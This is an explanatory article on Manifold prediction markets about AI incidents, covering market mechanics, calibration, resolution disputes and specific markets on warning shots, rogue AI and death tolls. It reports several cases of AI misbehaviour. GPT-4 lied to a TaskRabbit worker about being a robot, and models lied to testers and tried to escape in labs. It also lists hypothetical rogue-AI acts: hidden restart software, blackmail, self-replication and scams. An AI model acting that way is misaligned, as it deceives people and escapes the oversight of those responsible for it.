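# Manifold's prediction markets on AI incidents, misuse and warning shots

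## How a Manifold market on an AI incident works

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money on questions about the future. Users trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a share serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. Anyone can write a question, and since about 2022 users have written many about harm from AI, such as whether an AI system will kill people or break into computers by some date. A typical one, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, concerns damages of more than $100 million during 2026. In May 2026 it had 26 traders and a price of 25%. The reliability of that estimate depends on how much play money it takes to move the price and on who will decide whether an incident counts.

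### Shares, pools and prices

Manifold traders bet with a currency called mana (Ṁ). According to Manifold's FAQ, as of April 2026, every new user gets Ṁ1,000 free and can buy more, but nobody can convert mana back into cash. In a yes/no market, traders spend mana on YES or NO shares. When the market ends, each share of the correct answer pays Ṁ1 and the others pay nothing. A trader who thinks an event is 40% likely should therefore expect to profit from buying YES at Ṁ0.25, and buying pushes the price up. The price of a YES share, written as a percentage, is the market's current probability of YES.

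Buyers don't have to wait for a seller. A formula called an automated market maker holds a pool of both kinds of share and trades with all comers. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, which documents the rules of 2022, gives the principle. One YES share and one NO share are together always worth Ṁ1, since exactly one of them will pay. So a Ṁ20 bet on YES creates 20 new shares of each kind, which all go into the pool. The bettor then receives YES shares out of the pool until the weighted geometric mean of the two sides is back where it was. The weights come from the opening probability that the question's author chose. For a market that opened at 50% they are equal, and the rule comes down to keeping a product constant:

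YES pool × NO pool = constant

price of YES = NO pool ÷ (YES pool + NO pool)

The same arithmetic appears in Docs.rs' *prediction_market/lib.rs*, an outside programmer's version of the formula. Take a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares, whose product is 10,000. A Ṁ20 bet on YES first makes it 120 and 120. To get back to 10,000 with 120 NO shares, the YES side has to fall to 83.3, so the bettor walks away with 36.7 YES shares at about Ṁ0.55 each. The new price is 120 ÷ 203.3, or 59%. Put the same Ṁ20 into a pool ten times as deep and the price barely stirs. Leaving fees aside, the formula gives:

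| Bet on YES, starting from 50% | New price, 100/100 pool | New price, 1,000/1,000 pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ṁ20 | 59% | 51% |
| Ṁ100 | 80% | 55% |
| Ṁ1,000 | 99% | 80% |

Markets on AI incidents often have between 5 and 70 traders. In 2022 a creator paid Ṁ100 to open a market, and the fee became its first liquidity. According to Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, the site then adds Ṁ20 for each of the first 50 traders and Ṁ5 for each one after that, which comes to Ṁ100 for five traders and Ṁ1,100 for seventy. A nine-point jump in a five-trader market may come from one person spending a fiftieth of the free starting balance. Even with seventy traders, a newcomer who stakes the whole balance can move the price a long way.

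Other users can move the price back by betting, and they stand to gain more the further it is from the truth, but this only happens if someone notices. A price can also hold steady even when traders disagree, because users can leave limit orders, which wait until the price reaches a level the user has set. Trades go against these orders before they reach the pool. One large standing order to buy NO at 30% will hold a market at or below 30% until other users have filled the whole order.

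### What the accuracy figures cover

In April 2025 Manifold told visitors that its forecasts were on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. The claim stood at the foot of ordinary market pages, including Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, which then had 40 traders and a price of 88%. (That one is a mirrored market, meaning that it copies a question from the forecasting site Metaculus.)

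Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so a claim like this has to rest on calibration, which means checking whether the answer turned out to be YES about 60% of the times the price was 60%. According to a March 2026 copy of Manifold's *Calibration*, the site takes an hourly sample of 2% of past trades on yes/no markets that have ended and had at least 15 traders. The sample then held 91,000 trades, with a Brier score of 0.173. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0. A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

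This is decent evidence about Manifold as a whole, but almost no evidence about a market on a rare AI disaster some years off. The sample omits every market with fewer than 15 traders. In Manifold's own data, calibration levels off somewhere between 10 and 20 traders, but the company had not yet studied the effect of liquidity. The sample also omits every market still open, which biases it toward YES, because a question about something happening "by 2030" can resolve YES on any day but can resolve NO only when 2030 comes. An error of four points hardly matters at 50%, but at 1% it is the difference between a one-in-a-hundred event and a one-in-twenty event.

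Brier scores can also be low simply because most answers are NO. Expertium, in *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026), corrected for this by comparing prices with a baseline that gives every market in a group the same forecast, the share of that group that ended in YES. Among 464 markets with the "ai-safety" tag, that share was 24%. Three days after opening, their prices beat the baseline by only 11%. Their Brier score was about 0.164, which is better than the site-wide figure, but forecasting 24% every time would have scored 0.184. Three days before the end, the advantage had grown to 66%. Across all topics, early prices were about 8 points too high, and prices in new markets with a year or more to go gave little more information than the base rate.

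Those numbers call for caution. A commenter pointed out that Expertium had filtered markets by how many traders they ended up with and how long they lasted, which nobody could have known at the time of the forecast. Expertium agreed and said the post would come down. Part of the upward bias also comes from a large batch of markets on New Year's resolutions, few of which came true.

There is still reason to expect prices on unlikely, distant events to be too high. A trader who thinks a 5% market should be at 1% must put up Ṁ95 to win Ṁ5, then wait for the deadline. Manifold lends users mana against their open positions, which makes the wait easier, but markets with ten or fewer traders don't qualify.

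Metaculus does not have this problem, because its users submit forecasts without staking anything. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, an early comparison, found an average Brier score of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold on 64 questions that appeared on both sites. The questions were not randomly selected, so this is weak evidence about AI incidents in particular.

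### Who decides the outcome

The user who writes a market, called its creator, normally also resolves it, which means closing it permanently with an official answer. Manifold's founders, James, Stephen and Austin, said that letting users write and resolve their own markets set the site apart from its rivals, where a central team picks the questions. Creators are supposed to publish resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as YES, but the FAQ otherwise lets them use their judgment.

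A market can resolve to YES, NO, a percentage or N/A. If it resolves to 30%, a hundred YES shares pay Ṁ30 and a hundred NO shares pay Ṁ70. N/A cancels the market, returns everyone's mana and takes back any profit that traders made by selling early. In 2022 creators could choose N/A. By April 2026 only moderators and staff could, and Manifold warned creators not to write markets that depend on it. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues for percentages when something half happened. A creator who thinks the facts amount to 75% of a YES can resolve the market to 75%.

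Manifold's rules allow moderators to correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but the creator's reading stands if it is defensible, "even if poorly". If the creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must unanimously agree on a reading. Otherwise, the market resolves to N/A.

Creators may also add to the rules while people are betting, and Manifold expects them to do so when the criteria prove vague or events make them outdated. For example, the creator of *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* initially excluded cases where people merely use an AI as a tool, as they might use Photoshop, and included campaigns that humans start but an AI largely leads. Anything in between would resolve N/A. Under a clarification added in February 2025, a disaster counts if a human orders it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the AI only helps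 with research.

The clarification changes what people are betting on. Discussions of AI risk usually separate misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, from a rogue AI incident, where an AI does or attempts harm against the intentions of its developers and users. The market could now resolve YES if a criminal told an AI agent to wreck a power grid and left it to work on its own, even though the AI had not gone rogue.

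The creator didn't write the text of that update. Manifold has an AI tool that turns creators' comments into additions to the rules. The tool was still new in February 2025, when one user opened *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update*, a market on how many of the user's own comments it would pick up. If the tool misses a comment, a ruling may never reach the description. Language models also write some of the original descriptions, including the one for the $100 million market. In a Manifold discussion about labelling AI-written text, one trader advised against betting on markets that use it, saying that the AI's criteria often contradict themselves and that the creator's later "corrections" can move the odds dramatically.

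### Betting on the ruling

A trader therefore has to forecast both the event and the creator's decision about it. The chance of a YES is the chance that the event happens and the creator accepts it, plus the chance that it doesn't happen and the creator says YES anyway. Suppose a real incident has a 20% chance, the creator would recognise it 60% of the time, and, if there is no real incident, there is a 5% chance of a YES over something that shouldn't count. The right price is 12% + 4%, or 16%. When the event is rare, the price can depend mostly on the chance that the creator says YES by mistake. If a real incident has only a 2% chance, the right price is about 6%, and four fifths of it comes from the possibility of a mistaken YES.

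*Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a 2022 LessWrong post, illustrates this complaint about Manifold with a market on how much of Petrov Day would pass before someone pressed a red button that took down the LessWrong front page. The page went down within hours, and a trader could reasonably have bet on an early finish. The creator then ruled that the press didn't count because a bug had let an unauthorised user make it. The market stayed open, and the price moved against traders who had relied on the question's literal wording. The creator eventually resolved it N/A.

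Even strict rules can still miss a way that an event might happen. Someone replying to the post recalled a market about student debt relief on Kalshi, a real-money exchange. Its carefully written rules required an executive order or a law, but the government announced the relief by another route.

*Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collected more such cases in early 2026, all from Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket. Traders have a rude word, "rulescuck", for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses on a technicality. Polymarket users bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. It was unclear whether the jacket he then wore counted as one, and after several reversals the market resolved to NO. Polymarket's market on an invasion of Venezuela also resolved to NO, even though American forces had bombed the country and seized its president,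 because the rules defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Kalshi paid out on the first figure the *New York Times* published for the Oscars audience, although the paper published a higher one the next day.

The column treats nearly all of these as honest disputes over wording, and says it is doubtful that anyone can write rules for every possible state of the world. That seems right, and AI incidents look harder to judge than suits. Well-informed people can dispute for months whether an AI "caused" a loss or acted "independently". Kalshi has staff to decide and Polymarket holds a vote, but on Manifold the decision usually falls to one person, who may have written the question in a few minutes. One trader predicted that nothing would meet the strict criteria of Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* and that this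 would reveal "more about the resolver than the question".

### Two meanings of "warning shot"

The phrase "warning shot" causes particular trouble because it has two senses. In the looser sense, it means an event short of catastrophe that compellingly shows the dangers of AI. In the stricter sense, the event must also make people change course, so an incident can easily qualify in the first sense but not the second.

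*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an essay in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the looser sense and argues that such events may achieve very little. Its main example is COVID. Researchers still dispute whether the virus leaked from a laboratory, but the essay argues that even a remote chance of a leak should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, which make viruses deadlier or more contagious. As of August 2025, those experiments were continuing largely as before. By then, AI models had also lied to testers and tried to escape in laboratory settings, and the world had responded with what the essay calls "a collective shrug". A disaster could even push policy the wrong way. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly for defence.

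The stricter sense therefore requires several things to happen after the harm. The public has to see that AI was responsible, which could be very hard to show for a pandemic. People then have to want restraint more than they want AI defences, and governments have to act on it. A market on the looser sense can resolve soon after a well-documented incident. For a market on the stricter sense, someone has to judge why a government or company acted as it did, and the deadline may pass before the inquiry ends. If the two markets share a deadline and a description of the event, the stricter one should never have the higher price.

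## 2022 to early 2025: markets on warning shots and rogue AI

An early market by the AI researcher Leo Gao, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, uses the stricter sense of "warning shot". It resolves YES only if a single event makes several major AI developers shift sharply towards alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) at the same time. A series of smaller events that slowly changes attitudes doesn't count, and neither does an event that changes only one company's course. The event can be a catastrophic failure or a compelling demonstration that one could happen.

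Gao's rules give two ways to recognise a sharp turn. A company might publicly call the event a warning shot and announce new priorities, such as no longer publishing research on making AI more capable. Or its published work might shift suddenly towards alignment after an event that people broadly accept as a warning shot. An announcement is much easier for an outsider to check, but the company could make one and then carry on much as before.

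The rules are unclear about how many companies must change course. One sentence accepts a small group of labs if there are "more than 2" of them. Further down, the rules require "at least two" from a list: OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and BAAI, an AI institute in Beijing. Both conditions can hold if at least three labs must change course and at least two of them must be on the list. But one trader read the requirement as two organisations and gave that as a reason for not betting the price lower. The list also omits Anthropic, so a change of course by OpenAI and Anthropic alone would not count. Google and DeepMind are listed separately, although their shared parent company merged their main AI labs in 2023, so one corporate decision might satisfy the two-company requirement.

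OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for about eight months before releasing it in March 2023, and a trader suggested in the comments that the wait might count as a shift in behaviour, though hardly a sudden one. The thread also quotes OpenAI's safety report on the model. In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. In an early ruling, Gao said that the delay didn't count in spirit or by the letter, because it continued a gradual trend, no single event had obviously prompted it, and none of the candidate events had made other labs suddenly change course. A label on the reply shows that Gao was betting on NO.

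Another commenter argued that the market's question was the wrong one, because AI models had already shown deception and instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same things, such as resources or protection from shutdown. This person thought the real question was whether companies would need a warning shot. In the looser sense of "warning shot", the commenter could have called the market YES already, but under Gao's rules the evidence doesn't count until the companies react.

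### A flat price with a moving deadline

On 5 April 2025 Gao's market had 67 traders and a price of 16%. By 14 December, Manifold had it at 18%, with 69 traders. This looks like a market where nothing much happened, but more than eight months of the remaining time had gone. If traders think an event is equally likely in every month, the price should sink as the months go by without it. The chance per month that a price implies is:

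monthly chance = 1 − (1 − price)^(1 ÷ months left)

In April, with about 18.5 months left, a price of 16% implied a chance of 0.9% a month. In December, with about 10.2 months left, 18% implied 1.9% a month, double the April rate. If traders had kept to the April rate, the price would have fallen to about 9%.

Total trading rose only from Ṁ4,959 to Ṁ5,252 in eight months, so neglect explains the flat price at least as well as the possibility that traders had come to think a warning shot was twice as likely. Traders also had little incentive to correct the price, since one who put the probability at 9% could expect to make only about 11% on NO shares by October 2026.

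### Attempts count, capability doesn't

The user vluzko wrote a much looser question, *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* In July 2025 it had 44 traders and a probability of 89%. It resolves YES if any major AI that nobody trained to cause harm causes or attempts significant harm, and the public learns of it. It can also resolve YES on private information if vluzko may legally use it. "Major" means close to the best AI available, even if few people use it.

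If the deadline is the start of 2029, 89% implies a chance of about 5% a month, several times the rate in Gao's market. Much of the difference comes from the wording, which requires only that one model misbehave once, even if the harm doesn't happen and no company responds. The rules also don't exclude behaviour in a safety test.

The rules even relax what an attempt is. Since many models have no meaningful agency, vluzko promised to read the word liberally, and a chatbot that started advising people not to install security updates on their phones would count, even without any plan behind the advice. Other examples are more sinister:

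- A coding assistant installs hidden software that will switch it back on if anyone turns it off.
- A chatbot's output lets it run arbitrary code on the servers that host it.
- A chatbot blackmails users with information they have given it, and is able to carry out the threat.

Occasional dumb advice from ChatGPT doesn't count as a rogue AI incident, even if following it would be harmful. Bad advice about security updates does count, so the distinction is rather narrow.

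An AI that is only more capable than expected doesn't count either. If a graduate student trains an AI to break out of toy sandboxes (sealed environments where programs can run without touching anything else) and it then breaks out of a commercial one, that is a NO. The market is about AIs that spontaneously develop harmful goals, and this one is only better than expected at what the student taught it. The principle is clear, but it would be hard to apply to an AI agent that broke into someone's computer to finish a legitimate task.

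### A warning that ends with a billion deaths

The user PipFoweraker tried to measure how long a warning people would get. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable …* resolves YES if the first "gigadeath", an event that kills a billion people, comes more than a year after people identify and agree on the hundredth "agentic" death from AI. The description leaves the list of deaths, and the method for agreeing on them, to be determined.

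Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, asked what "agentic" meant. He asked whether it would be enough for AI medical assistants to make errors that killed a hundred patients over months or years, or whether an AI had to blow up an office building. PipFoweraker replied that a death had to be attributable to a particular model's input. PipFoweraker excluded medical errors because humans currently take the blame for them, and said the office building was "closer to yes".

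Bensinger also objected that the market, as he read it, resolves only if AI kills at least a billion people, and that very few traders expect Manifold to survive that. A correct forecast would then earn nothing. PipFoweraker accepted the point and added a note about the risks to liquidity and resolution, but a note can't fix the incentive. The price in April 2026 was 87%, based on five traders and Ṁ281 of trading, and is no evidence of how long a warning would last.

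Bensinger proposed a replacement that people could live to resolve. It required a sudden disaster, like the September 11 attacks, in which AI systems directly and dramatically cause at least a hundred deaths. The disaster had to happen before AI can do all the major categories of human scientific work in at least one hard science. These terms exclude a slow build-up of medical errors and replace the billion deaths with a milestone in ability, although someone would still have to judge when AI had reached it. He also offered a version that allowed two more years after the milestone, but thought that would be at least ten years too late for a warning shot.

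### Questions copied from Metaculus

Mirrored markets follow Metaculus's ruling, which removes the Manifold creator's discretion but can introduce other faults. One example is the market on independent unauthorised access by an AI (88% in April 2025, 40 traders). Its background text explains "independently" by contrast with a 2018 case of misuse, in which a hacker used an AI-controlled network of hijacked machines to access TaskRabbit's data on over three million users. When the question was written, nobody had yet reported an AI acting without human guidance, but in July 2026, according to Scientific American, OpenAI admitted that its own AI had breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

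The title gives a deadline of 2033, but a trader noticed that the market closes in 2030. The creator had copied the date when forecasting closes on Metaculus. A price of 88% implies a monthly chance of 2.3% if the event can happen until 2033, and 3.7% if it must happen before 2030. Traders with the same views about AI could therefore disagree about the right price if they used different deadlines.

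Metaculus also ran a version with a deadline of 1 January 2025. It opened on 9 December 2024, drew a combined forecast of 5% from 29 people, and resolved No. The forecast was low mostly because the window was short, but it was still too high to be consistent with the 2033 question, which stood at 95% on Metaculus that autumn. A constant rate that gives 95% by 2033 would give only about 2% in three weeks.

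The mirrored markets with deadlines before 2025 provide little evidence about independence. Manifold's *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed* required people to blame an AI cyberattack for the theft. It resolved NO on 1 January 2025, after six traders had traded Ṁ203. The Metaculus original, by dschwarz and will_aldred, stood at 5% in late 2024, with 63 forecasters. Their 2023 question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely attributed* ended at 0.5%, with 84 forecasters, and resolved No on 15 January 2025. The most successful trader on Manifold's copy made Ṁ56. A third Manifold market, *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country be widely attributed*, had nine traders and also resolved NO.

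These results are weaker evidence than they look. According to the theft question's background, stolen intellectual property is worth $2 trillion to $6 trillion a year, so the $10 million threshold is tiny. The "widely attributed" requirement is harder to meet, because thieves don't publish their methods and a victim may never learn whether an AI or a person found the way in. A NO means that nobody established an AI's role to general satisfaction, though an AI may still have played one.

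Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way* set a lower bar for the AI's role. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, only had to be an important tool in the attack. Credible sources also had to report a death, $10 million of damage, or a shutdown of basic functions at a hospital, a government facility or a company worth at least $100 million. A user added Ṁ1,000 to the market to see whether Manifold's traders could beat Metaculus if they had a reason to try. The market resolved NO on 3 January 2025, after 33 traders had traded about Ṁ22,000. One of them had asked whether a flood of LLM-written phishing emails would count if it was too large for a small team to manage by hand, but nobody answered in the thread.

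### Haiku's warning signs

The user Haiku wrote far more detailed rules for *AI Warning Signs*, a series of mirrored Manifold markets with a common deadline, the start of 2030. The most heavily traded of those discussed here concerns an AI that copies itself across the internet like a virus. In April 2025 it had 18 traders and a price of 82%, the same price as on 31 January. Users had traded only Ṁ5 in between, according to Manifold's running totals.

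The market resolves YES only if an AI built on a large language model or similar system copies itself onto at least 50 devices. At least one copy must then make copies of its own, and at least ten of the devices must belong to a different person or company from the rest. The AI may trick a victim into clicking a link and may send data back to whoever released it, but it can't wait for that person's signal before it continues spreading.

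Other creators used criteria that were easier to meet. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required a chain of only three computers, with the AI on each breaking into the next, or overwhelming evidence that such a chain existed. In December 2024 the market was at 12%, with 105 traders, and it resolved NO on 6 January. Manifold's *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* has no minimum number of devices and would accept a virus with a neural network as just one component, provided the creator finds the evidence compelling.

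Haiku's market on scams is stricter about motive. In May 2025 it stood at 60%, with nine traders. It resolves YES only if an AI deliberately cheats someone out of at least $500 without being explicitly told to scam or break the law. The AI may be told to make $1,000 "WHATEVER IT TAKES!", but the scam has to be its own idea. Someone must also establish intent, for example from logs of the model's reasoning, so a model that makes up a falsehood in confusion doesn't qualify. Safety tests don't count, but an accident inside an AI company can if it cheats a real person.

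The deadlines differ too much for the prices to be compared directly, but the implied rates can be:

| Market | Price | Traders | Deadline | Implied chance per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot (Gao) | 16%, April 2025 | 67 | October 2026 | 0.9% |
| Uninstructed scam (Haiku) | 60%, May 2025 | 9 | Start of 2030 | 1.6% |
| Self-replication (Haiku) | 82%, April 2025 | 18 | Start of 2030 | 3.0% |
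| Rogue AI incident (vluzko) | 89%, July 2025 | 44 | Start of 2029 | 5% |

A $500 scam has about half the implied rate of a virus on 50 devices, even though it sounds far more ordinary. This is probably because the markets treat misuse differently. The self-replication market can resolve YES if a criminal releases the AI on purpose, whereas the scam market excludes any fraud that a human intended. Whether a market counts misuse can therefore matter more than the size of the harm. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post comparing forecasts on the two sites, gives a similar explanation for why a market on a million deaths was priced above one on 100,000. The larger disaster could come from misuse, or qualify through economic damage alone.

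The same post reported a market on at least 10,000 deaths at 56% and the market on at least 1,000 at 55%, so at least one of the prices was wrong. Thinly traded markets like Haiku's produce such inconsistencies. Another in the series, on whether a country will threaten or attack a rival explicitly because of its progress in AI, had ten traders in October 2025, when it stood at 59%. Cumulative trading on the scam market was Ṁ762 in both May and July 2025, so nobody had bet on it for about two months.

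## 2025: markets on deaths, damage and lists of incidents

Markets on large-scale harm should be easier to resolve than markets on rogue AI, because deaths and financial losses are easier to measure than an AI's motives. Someone still has to decide which deaths belong to the same incident and whether an AI caused them. Oleg Eterevsky, who created the market on $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths, spent about a year answering traders' questions on these points.

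### A billion dollars or a hundred lives

The market has a separate probability for each deadline from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030. Under Eterevsky's rules on Manifold, an incident must do $1 billion of damage, and each death counts as $10 million. A hundred deaths would be enough, as would 40 deaths and $600 million of other damage. The damage must all come from a single event, so a thousand small frauds can't be added together to reach the threshold. Eterevsky says a chatbot that convinced 100 people to kill themselves would count, which fits the single-event rule poorly because the deaths would presumably happen at different times and in different places.

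The harm must be one that wouldn't have happened without the AI, and the AI must be fairly advanced. Ordinary software bugs and failures of narrow systems such as speech recognition don't count. The crash of an AI-piloted aircraft or the collapse of an AI-designed building could count.

Falls in share prices generally don't count. The market would resolve NO if investors sold a company's shares because its chatbot said something awful, or if there were a brief crash like the one in 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour. Without this exclusion the $1 billion threshold would mean little, because a trillion-dollar company loses that much value when its shares fall 0.1%.

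Traders mostly asked how much of the work the AI had to do. One suggested the market might already resolve YES if ChatGPT had written the bug in the CrowdStrike security update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Someone, apparently Eterevsky, replied that they were hesitant to blame the AI if a person had reviewed, edited and submitted the code. They said many programmers use smart autocomplete and nobody blames it for their bugs.

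Another trader, dph121, asked about people who fail to check on an AI when their contract requires it. Eterevsky called that a clear YES. The two answers fit together awkwardly, because a YES may become a NO if a reviewer looks at the AI's work and misses a fatal error, but it stays a YES if the reviewer never looks.

Eterevsky was less sure about terrorists who use ChatGPT to build a bomb. He would count it if ChatGPT invented a new type of bomb that made a much bigger explosion, but not if it only helped them build a normal bomb, which they could have done from a manual. This test depends on how much the AI adds to what people could do anyway. Under the February 2025 clarification, the test is instead whether the AI does the planning. An attack that people planned themselves, using a new bomb invented by an AI, therefore seems not to count under the clarification, although it would have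 counted under the earlier test.

Eterevsky planned to resolve the affected year N/A in borderline cases. When dph121 objected that this would take back traders' profits, Eterevsky said he could perhaps use 50% instead, but thought anything finer would be too subjective.

### The safe year and the dangerous year

Each deadline has its own price, so it is possible to work out what traders were implying about each year. The chance that the first qualifying incident comes in a given year, if none has come before, is:

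chance in the year = (price for that year − price for the year before) ÷ (100% − price for the year before)

Manifold had 70 traders on the market in April 2025 and 71 in October.

| Deadline (end of) | Price, April 2025 | Price, October 2025 | Chance in that year, April | Chance in that year, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% | 15% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% | 22% | 18% |
| 2027 | 45% | 45% | 17% | 27% |
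| 2028 | 53% | 54% | 15% | 16% |
| 2029 | 55% | 62% | 4% | 17% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% | 36% | 24% |

In April, the prices implied that 2030 would be about eight times as dangerous as 2029. It is hard to think of a view of AI that would justify this. Probably, different people had bet on different deadlines and nobody had compared the prices.

A trader who noticed this could have bought 100 YES shares for 2029 and 100 NO shares for 2030. At the quoted prices these cost Ṁ84 together, and they pay Ṁ100 unless the first incident happens in 2030 itself. Someone who put the chance of that at 8% would expect to make only about Ṁ8, and might have to wait more than five years for it. In July all six prices were the same as in April, and Manifold had recorded only Ṁ102 of further trading across the whole market. By October the dip in the 2029 price had mostly gone, but the 2030 price still hadn't moved.

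The price for 2025 fell, but probably not fast enough. In April, a price of 15% implied a chance of about 1.9% a month. In October, with at most three months left, a price of 8% implied at least 2.7% a month, while the same traders' prices for 2026 implied only 1.7%. Late 2025 wasn't obviously more dangerous than 2026, so 8% looks too high.

### Why extinction markets are hard to read

The user ScroogeMcDuck created a series of death-toll markets out of frustration with questions like "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2040?". ScroogeMcDuck wrote in *The curve of AI death* that prices on such questions work more like opinion polls. As with PipFoweraker's market on a billion deaths, a correct bet on YES would earn nothing. A bet on NO will pay out, but only after years in which the mana could have earned more elsewhere.

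The same problem affects markets on disasters short of extinction. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* had seven traders and a price of 5% in March 2025. A commenter, evidently Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. The market can pay out only if AI kills around half a billion people and Manifold keeps working.

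A trader might think there is a 20% chance of such a disaster, and that in three quarters of those cases nobody would survive to trade. The trader can ignore those cases, which have a total probability of 15%, because no bet would pay out in them. The disaster happens in 5 of the remaining 85 percentage points, so the trader should pay about 6% for YES. A market price of 6% could therefore come from someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 20%.

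ScroogeMcDuck's alternative was to ask about disasters of many sizes, most of which would leave enough survivors for the bets to be settled. ScroogeMcDuck thought AI disasters would probably follow a power law, as plagues, wars and financial crises do, with events ten times as large being rarer by a fixed factor. Some people expect a much more abrupt pattern, in which self-driving cars kill a few people and then, a few years later, eight billion people die in the same second. ScroogeMcDuck thought their arguments were too weak to justify departing so far from the usual pattern.

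Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* lists the prices of the whole series in April 2025. Nine people had traded on the ten-million market. The last column shows what the chances would be if they fell by the same factor at each step from the first price to the last.

| Deaths before 2040 | Price, April 2025 | Constant-factor curve |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% | 78% |
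| At least 1,000 | 60% | 55% |
| At least 10,000 | 36% | 39% |
| At least 100,000 | 29% | 28% |
| At least 1 million | 25% | 20% |
| At least 10 million | 18% | 14% |
| At least 100 million | 16% | 10% |
| At least 1 billion | 7% | 7% |

The prices stay within six points of the curve, but the curve is shallow, with a factor of about 0.71. If AI causes a disaster that kills 100 people, the prices imply a 9% chance of one that kills a billion. This is weak evidence about AI, because traders had put only Ṁ262 into the ten-million market and anyone who had read ScroogeMcDuck's explanation knew what shape the curve was supposed to have.

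The series with a 2029 deadline, also by ScroogeMcDuck, produced the contradiction mentioned earlier, with 10,000 deaths at 56% and 1,000 deaths at 55%. A trader could have profited from this without any opinion about AI. At those prices, a hundred YES shares on 1,000 deaths and a hundred NO shares on 10,000 cost Ṁ99 together and pay at least Ṁ100 whatever happens. But a profit of Ṁ1, possibly after several years, is hardly worth the effort, and buying the shares would have moved the prices and reduced the profit.

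A market can avoid such contradictions by dividing the possibilities into ranges whose prices must add up to 100%. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* does this for harm an AI causes within three days, by 2027. In December 2025, its three traders put 64% on the lowest range, below 100 deaths or $100 million in damage.

 

But the page also gave an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. Nearly all of that must come from the 5% chance that traders gave the open-ended top range, above 100,000 deaths. The market equates 1,000 deaths with $1 billion, or $1 million per death, which is a tenth of Eterevsky's figure.

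Under ScroogeMcDuck's rules, deaths over several months count together if the same glitch caused them. The AI must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. Deaths don't count if the AI was correctly following the orders of someone with the authority to give them.

One trader asked about a laboratory that uses AI to design a bioweapon and starts a pandemic that kills more than ten million people. ScroogeMcDuck hadn't decided whether to blame the AI in that case. An obvious human blunder or a poor safety record at the laboratory would count against blaming it, and a large AI contribution to the disease's spread and deadliness would count in favour. This gap is serious because Yudkowsky thought an AI-assisted pandemic was the most likely way to kill half a billion people and leave Manifold running. The prices at the top of the curve may depend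 mostly on this decision. ScroogeMcDuck called it "shameful" for a market maker to leave such large ambiguities.

### A list of incidents for one year

The user ProjectVictory took a different approach and listed smaller incidents that might happen in 2025. Manifold had 20 traders on the list in April 2025 and 27 in May. These are nine of its thirteen open options:

| Incident in 2025 | April | May |
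|---|---|---|
| Deadly self-driving accident, driver present | 83% | 77% |
| Prompt injection affecting users of a live system | 76% | 70% |
| Cybersecurity incident caused by AI-written code | 68% | 64% |
| Another deadly crime planned with a language model | 66% | 66% |
| Deadly incident with autonomous military equipment | 62% | 56% |
| Deadly incident caused by a medical AI | 43% | 33% |
| Cybersecurity incident from a misaligned agent | 40% | 46% |
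| Serious incident from a misaligned agent | 38% | 47% |
| Serious incident of AI persuasion or blackmail | 37% | 38% |

Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the text that an AI reads, so that it obeys the attacker. The thirteen prices add up to the number of incidents that traders expected, which was about seven in both April and May. Nine of the prices fell between the two months, as they should when time passes without an incident. The two for misaligned agents rose, even though ProjectVictory had made their criteria the strictest. Those criteria require someone to show unambiguously that the AI acted maliciously and intentionally, in pursuit of goals that its user or developers didn't intend.

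WilliamGunn, the trader who expected nothing to meet these criteria, argued that evidence about AI incidents is never direct and unambiguous. He suggested wording the options as "Will I believe that...", so that traders would know they were betting on ProjectVictory's judgement. He also suggested using public databases of AI incidents. ProjectVictory replied that the aim was to avoid resolving on speculation or rumours. Official confirmation that an AI was directly involved would be enough, without proof that the incident couldn't have happened without it. Eterevsky's market does require such proof, so a costly data leak from AI-written code could count in ProjectVictory's market but not in Eterevsky's.

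WilliamGunn also raised the case of the man who used ChatGPT to plan the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025. ProjectVictory agreed that this was an AI safety incident but didn't think it fitted any of the options. The solution was to add an option for "another" such crime, since an option that resolved YES at once would have been pointless. As of Manifold's May copy, the only resolved option was a duplicate, which had resolved N/A.

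### Agent or tool

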